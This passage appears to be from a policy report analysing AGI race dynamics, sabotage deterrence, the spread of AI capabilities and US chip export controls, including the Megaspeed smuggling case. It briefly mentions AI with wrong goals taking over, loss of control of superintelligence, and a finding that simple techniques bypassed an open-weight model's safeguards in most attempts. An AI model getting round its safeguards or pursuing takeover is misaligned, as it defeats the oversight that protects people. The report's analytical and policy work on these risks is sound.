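Katzke and Futerman also show how a government might knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If an agreement lowered the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, they would not.

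### When accelerating pays

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out which of the two games states would be playing. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B.

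If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war. A country facing a cautious rival should therefore accelerate if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

The left side is the better chance of winning multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. If this product exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what RAND calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

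Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a gain worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the shared harm from accelerating is 10, both will accelerate. If it is 30, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual restraint is stable.

A mutual race is also stable, however great the shared harm. Once its rival has accelerated, a country suffers that harm whatever it does, but accelerating too raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50%. Its best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival. In this model, it should hold back only if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared harm.

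| Value of second place | Gain from accelerating alone | Confidence needed in rival's restraint if shared cost is 10 | Confidence needed if shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Never enough | 67% |
| 60 | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| 90 | 2 | 20% | 7% |

Making second place more valuable can end the prisoner's dilemma even if rushing to build AGI remains just as dangerous. Rivals also need less trust in each other to hold back.

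Abraham and colleagues extend the model to a race with many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. If the countries earn more when both are cautious than when both race, this threat can keep both cautious as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. The threat is much weaker when AGI is close, because a country that accelerates first may win before the other can punish it.

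The model also assumes that both governments agree on all the numbers. If second place is worth nothing and the United States puts the shared cost at 30 while China puts it at 10, China will accelerate. If the United States knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it thinks the race is a mistake for both. Persuading only one government of the danger may therefore not prevent a race.

### How much danger does racing add?

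Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing underestimate the shared cost, because they treat the danger as a technical problem that good engineering can solve. They list five possible catastrophes:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- The people who control an obedient AI misuse it.
- A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival.
- Repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses.
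- Competition leads people to hand over power to AI bit by bit.

Making AI reliably do what its developers intend directly addresses only the first of these five catastrophes. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and eliminating the first would lower it only to about 19%. Preventing the other four requires laws, negotiations and institutional changes, and a race leaves less time for these.

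Racing also makes technical safety work less useful. Many researchers test models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, but finding a problem helps only if the developer can then stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Racing brings better models sooner, which matters if safety research needs the most advanced AI to study and to help with the work. If those models did safety research twice as fast, they could make up for the time lost by racing. But a developer in a close race has a strong reason to use them to build the next model instead, which weakens this argument for racing.

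Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their payoffs to reflect these dangers, lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 for each country. Each country still does better by racing, both when the other holds back (4 rather than 3) and when the other races (1 rather than 0). To change that, they would also have to lower the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3. There is a good case for doing so, because most of the five catastrophes could happen even if only one country raced.

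They rely more on the point that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. This matters most if the rival has not yet decided. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, finds little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warns that American talk of a race could push it into one. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would have reason to appear relaxed.

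### Deploying an AGI that may be unsafe

RAND's model is about whether to hurry development. The author of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan, models a later decision, in which a state has an AGI that may be unsafe and expects a rival to deploy one if it waits. V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is what a catastrophe would cost each state. I is the cost of deployment, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The two payoffs are

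Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, because a catastrophe would strike both states. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If the follower gets nothing, leading is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and following is worth −200. A state therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss and would be better off if nobody deployed.

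Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers any AGI worth between 12.5 and 262.5. If the harm from a catastrophe doubles, the upper limit rises to 512.5 but the lower limit doesn't change. So a worse catastrophe makes more deployments irrational for the world but doesn't prevent any of them.

Sharing the benefits can change the decision, but only if the follower's share is large. If the follower gets 40%, leading is worth −162 and following −168, so the state still deploys. For an AGI worth 100, waiting becomes the better choice once the follower's share exceeds about 44%. Eliminating the suicide region completely would require a share of about 49%, almost an equal split.

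Tan suggests a treaty that obliges the winner to share its gains. But nobody could enforce the treaty against a winner that dominated everyone. The value of second place is more secure if the follower can protect it without the winner's cooperation, for instance by copying the technology or keeping a nuclear deterrent that still works. States have less reason to gamble on racing or sabotage if AGI turns out to be less decisive.

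Tan's result also depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. If neither state deploys, both get 0. In the original example, where the follower gains nothing, waiting is therefore better if the rival has less than a 65% chance of deploying. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 2,000, waiting is better up to 82.5%. So greater danger encourages restraint as long as the rival's choice is uncertain. In both Tan's model and RAND's, the danger stops deterring a state once it is sure that its rival will go ahead.

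Fear of catastrophe can even speed up deployment if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If the rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of being safe, letting it go first means a loss of 300 instead of 200, which adds another 100 to the advantage of deploying first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both sides can have it at once, since each may believe it is the more careful one.

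### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation. A state watching a rival approach superintelligence would fear domination if the rival kept control of its AI, and disaster if it didn't. Either way, it would have reason to disable the project first. If every state expects this, none should make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position.

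They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as interfering with training so that the finished model disappoints, or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

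In RAND's model, sabotage would reduce the advantage of accelerating. If a rival's repeated sabotage cut a country's chance of winning by accelerating alone from 70% to 55%, the country's gain from accelerating would fall from 20 to 5. The threat of sabotage could therefore discourage racing even if second place were worth nothing. But the model leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war.

A state considering sabotage would have serious difficulty knowing when to act, because companies automate AI research gradually, whereas a missile launch is a distinct event. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work, for example, grew over months, and no single day was an obvious time for a rival to intervene. The state may be too late if it waits, but acting early means attacking what looks like ordinary business.

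Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to solve much of this problem. They write that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. Spying would probably reveal a very large project but might not reveal how close the project was to a decisive lead, which its own researchers may not know.

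The leader could also try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be difficult to cool and expand, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat after it opened.

This reply is less convincing if the leader spreads its work over many ordinary data centres. Katzke and Futerman accept that a project would be harder to recognise if developers learned to train AI across scattered sites or needed much less compute. Destroying a data centre also leaves the staff's knowledge and any backup copies of the weights intact, so sabotage mainly delays the leader. To catch up, a rival six months behind would have to set the leader back six months, and do so again each time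 the leader pulled ahead.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate into war between nuclear powers. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. Training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which would help to hide such attacks and limit the diplomatic damage.

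Secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, however. A victim that blames bad luck loses time but has no new reason to stop. States could announce that they are willing to sabotage projects without admitting to any particular attack, but then every failed training run might look like an attack. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a way to slow a leader than as a way to keep a stable peace. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will push states towards inspections and agreed limits.

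### Would a state start a preventive war?

A missile strike on a rival's data centres would be a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but it gives several reasons to doubt they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as training a computer program.

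The nuclear record mostly supports these doubts. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but it let China test a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on data centres in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, would be far more dangerous.

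The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the main evidence on the other side, because the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, could clearly demand that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and could start with a naval blockade instead of an attack. A government worried about a rival's AI might have no comparable evidence, and would find it harder to check whether the rival had complied with a demand.

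Clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would make an attack more likely. Suppose leaders think nuclear war and domination by a rival would be equally bad. If an attack would cut the chance of domination from 20% to 10% but carry a 15% risk of nuclear war, they should not attack. If they believed the chance of domination was 80% and an attack would cut it to 40%, the same 15% risk would look worth taking. Leaders who deny that AI could be decisive therefore have less reason to start a war over it, but they may also ignore the danger of losing control of their own AI.

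A race could also lead to war less directly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between China and the United States. In a crisis over the island, each side would have to consider how fighting would affect its own AI programme and its rival's.

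## How fast do AI capabilities spread if nobody stops them?

A government's choice to race, wait or turn to sabotage depends partly on how soon others would catch up if nobody stopped them, and so does the value of limiting access to AGI. There would be little need for a limit if followers took ten years to match the leader, but if they take five months, a limit has to slow down every capable follower almost at once.

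All measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread were made with some limits already in place. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the leading companies do not release the weights of their best models. Without these limits, followers would probably be closer behind.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between leaders and followers in time. They take a follower's model and find the date when a leader first released a model that scored as well.

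*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the leading models as of December 3, 2026, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

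The measured gap depends on the day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day every day. Epoch AI therefore averages the daily gap over a period. To allow for noise in the scores, it also counts a follower as level with an older model if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled results. This favors followers, because if their estimated score had to be higher, the average gap for early 2026 would be six months instead of four.

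Other groups test particular abilities. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Lee and Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead combined benchmarks from several fields.

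| Measured by | Follower | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
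| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | Several fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | General ability | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Even for a single model, the gap varies with the test. On short hacking exercises, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier. Longer tasks are closer to what an AGI would have to do, so the larger gap may be the better guide, though AISI has fewer such tests and trusts them less.

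Developers' own results can flatter their models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Both results can be right, because a model can be close to the leaders in most fields and far behind in one. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to expressing the gap as a single number for this reason.

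Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models. The second reason matters more for AGI, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research or find weaknesses in encryption. If a leader keeps each model private for three months and its follower releases immediately, a measured gap of four months means a true gap of seven months.

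Other errors make followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, whereas someone with the weights can adapt a model to a single purpose. A follower's model may also be good enough for that purpose long before it matches the leader's overall score.

### Is the gap closing?

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one popular index and found that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier would close on that date. The title was partly a joke. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. By Raschka's calculation, which used a different index from the same company, the best open-weight model was still three months behind on December 3.

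Other evidence is mixed. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but Lee and Barry's later figure is near the top of that newer range. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in under a year, but Dborin's example is a reason to distrust such extrapolations. Followers have probably stayed roughly three to eight months behind.

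### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how followers can keep arriving while leaders stay ahead. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function *f*<sub>h</sub> gives the number of computing operations that money buys, which rises as hardware gets cheaper, and *f*<sub>a</sub> gives the performance those operations produce, which rises as algorithms improve.

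Both improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. There is also a performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first. By the time an individual can afford an ability that only a large company once had, the company has a much better one.

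*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability by a factor of about six each year. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It measures the effect of compute using three families of Meta's Llama models, within which only the scale of training differed. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability. Among leading models, better algorithms added 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

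Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to train today and the price falls sixfold a year. It costs about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three. It reaches $1 million after

ln(1,000) / ln(6) ≈ 3.9 years

So an ability that only a few companies and governments can afford comes within reach of a small business in about four years.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on the Llama family used. The newest family alone gives twentyfold, which they distrust. They get ninefold when they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold, and adds that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

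| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from $1 billion to $1 million | Years if hardware also improves 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9-fold | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Some followers have cut the compute they need faster than the sixfold rate predicts. Epoch AI's data include a speculative estimate that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored nearly as well after training with about an eleventh as much compute. At a sixfold yearly gain, an elevenfold saving should take 16 months. The estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, or Moonshot may have had unusually good methods. Followers can also catch up faster through distillation.

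A company also doesn't need to be giant to follow the leaders closely. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its developer, Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, though investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026.

### What the training bill leaves out

The $1 million in the example pays only for the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments and, increasingly, for generating training data. Good data may be scarce in specialised fields, and running a large training job takes skilled engineers.

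The estimate also depends on the follower knowing the best methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now reach other developers mainly when staff change jobs, secrets leak, or somebody else has the same idea. An actor with $1 million and no contacts at other developers would have to wait longer than 3.9 years, unless somebody released the weights and it could use them without training its own model.

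Once an actor has a model, running one copy is fairly cheap. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

Much of the economic and military value of AGI would come from running millions of copies, which takes far more compute than running a few. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same AGI and used their compute equally well, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. A small group with the same AGI but only a single rack of chips could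 run very few copies by comparison.

### Keeping an ability rare or keeping a lead

Keeping a particular ability out of most people's hands, as opposed to staying ahead of rivals, gets harder for a government every year. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls sixfold each year, the same ability will need about 2,800 chips in two years and 460 in three. Inspectors who can find a cluster of 100,000 chips may miss one of 460. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, they would have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute to keep detecting the same ability. Any rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute has the same problem.

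Staying ahead does not necessarily get harder as algorithms improve, because the leader benefits too. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. A follower with a fixed compute budget would therefore gain about 0.3 units a year, even if it learned every new method immediately, and would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. Followers have avoided this by increasing their compute budgets or finding shortcuts.

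A lead can still lose its value if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Followers catch up because leaders can't pull away. But in direct contests, even a small lead can be valuable. In financial trading, for example, a tiny advantage in speed may win most of the profit. Nobody knows which pattern AGI would follow, and it may well differ between uses.

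### Is an old AGI dangerous if the leaders have better ones?

An outdated AGI would be a poor tool for conquest, because its owner would have to defeat opponents with better systems and more copies running. Old systems are dangerous mainly when they can do harm that better systems cannot prevent. In Bostrom's terms, a large lead offers some protection against the "safe first strike" but much less against "easy nukes".

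Computer security offers the best evidence so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had strong abilities of the same kind. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

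The head start helped, since defenders could repair many flaws before GLM-5.3 existed. But they also have to get the repairs to users before attackers can exploit the flaws. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A better AI for finding flaws would not have helped Firefox's makers, who already knew about these flaws and had written the repairs but needed to deliver them faster.

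A wave of disclosures of serious vulnerabilities in October 2026 became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert saw reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

Biology may be worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Some biological tools also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth as many operations to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same period. A large lead at the frontier offers little protection against abilities like these, and limits aimed only at the largest training runs would not restrict them.

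### How much time a limit has to gain

A limit must delay followers long enough for defenders to prepare. Defenders can be slow. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI's switch to new encryption will run into 2027. If an important defence takes 18 months to put in place and followers would otherwise catch up in six, the limit has to delay them by 12 months.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as estimated, halving the compute available to a follower that trains its own model delays it by about 5 months, and cutting that compute to a sixth delays it by a year. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the same cuts delay it by about 8 and 20 months, so limits on compute are more effective when algorithms improve slowly. Each cut delays the follower only once. To keep the ability out of its reach for a second year at the sixfold rate, a government would have to cut the follower's compute to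 a thirty-sixth of the original amount.

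## Can access to AI chips be limited?

Governments that want to slow the spread of AGI usually start with chips, because most other things a developer needs can travel over the internet. A chip is a physical object, so its maker can count it, customs officers can seize it, and thieves can't copy it as they can model weights. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and AI developers need so many of them that a large project is hard to hide.

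Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. To finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A few hundred chips are much easier to hide than a cluster of that size. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a smuggler can move a million dollars' worth in a van.

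### The supply chain and its gaps

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's AI chips, largely to Nvidia's designs. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the best high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. The United States claims authority over much of this foreign production because it depends on American technology.

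| Stage | Control | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Export licences for machines, parts and servicing | Buy machines before a ban, or use older ones and expose each layer several times |
| Chip factories | Checks on who designed a chip and what it is for | Order through a shell company |
| High-bandwidth memory | Export licences | Build up stocks, or strip memory from other products |
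| Finished chips and servers | Licences based on performance, destination and the buyer's home country | Sell chips just below the performance limit, name a false buyer, or ship through a third country |
| Installed servers | Inspections and location checks | Move the servers after an inspection |
| Rented computing capacity | Licences for data centres that serve certain foreign customers | Rent through an intermediary, or in amounts below the limit |

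Controls near the top of the table work slowly but are hard to evade. Without the best lithography machines, a country makes fewer and worse chips for years, however good it is at smuggling. Controls near the bottom can take effect at once, but they depend on sellers and data-centre owners knowing who their customers really are.

Chip manufacturers can be deceived too. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which was under American sanctions.

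### American rules since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker versions that it could still sell there. In October 2023, the Commerce Department banned their sale too and extended the controls to the overseas operations of companies based in China. Nvidia then designed a still weaker chip, the H20.

American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It effectively banned H20 sales to China in April, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia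 sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue.

Nvidia was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers by March 2026, according to a caption in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). US officials have approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to a headline in EconoTimes, which also published *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, particularly as the Chinese government has at times discouraged companies from buying American chips.

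Policy tightened again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and made four main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.
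- Data centres anywhere need a licence to use such chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The second change closes a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. Some of this renting can continue, since officials will judge licence applications case by case and commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Data centres that already had customers covered by the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

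Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence once it supplies these customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. That many chips could perform just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year at 40% of their top speed.

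Data centres linked to work as a unit count together, but separate ones apparently do not. A Chinese company might therefore rent 750 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It would struggle to combine the chips for one large training run, but it could still use them for experiments or to run finished models.

The rule may not be final, given the politics behind it. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security is part of the Commerce Department, it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The day after it took effect, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes well beyond the rule. He added that he had not briefed his officials.

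Congress is trying to make some of the controls harder to reverse. On December 8, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House's annual defence bill now included three measures on chip exports. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes two of these measures in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than its extreme ultraviolet ones. The third measure, the Chip Security Act, as introduced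 in 2025, would have required exported AI chips to include a way to check their location.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how easily a buyer can satisfy rules that depend on where a company is based. Thairath Online traces it to a subsidiary of the Chinese games company 7Road. Five months after the first American chip controls, 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder.

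The October 2023 rule blocked sales to companies based in China wherever they operated. According to New York Times reporting cited by McGuire, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks later. Four days after that, Nvidia certified the company as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash.

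Megaspeed soon won a large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. It was formally a Singaporean company, so suppliers did not need a licence to sell it chips. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people who said Nvidia's sales team had introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before the 2022 controls.

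Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 for a report carried by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The approvals cover US$13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware whose export to China the United States restricts. An Alibaba subsidiary, Apex, appears in a US$2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a US$1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Each works out to about US$3.45 million a system, close to the price of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If the systems were such racks and the two entries do not overlap, the entries cover about 76,000 chips.

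The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after officials saw that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centres could hold, Tom's Hardware reported. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

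McGuire writes that after Nvidia's decision, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but its controls do not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them without a licence.

Accounts differ on why Commerce's own inquiry into Megaspeed stopped. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that it stopped after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. Both could be true. House Democrats have asked Commerce for its records.

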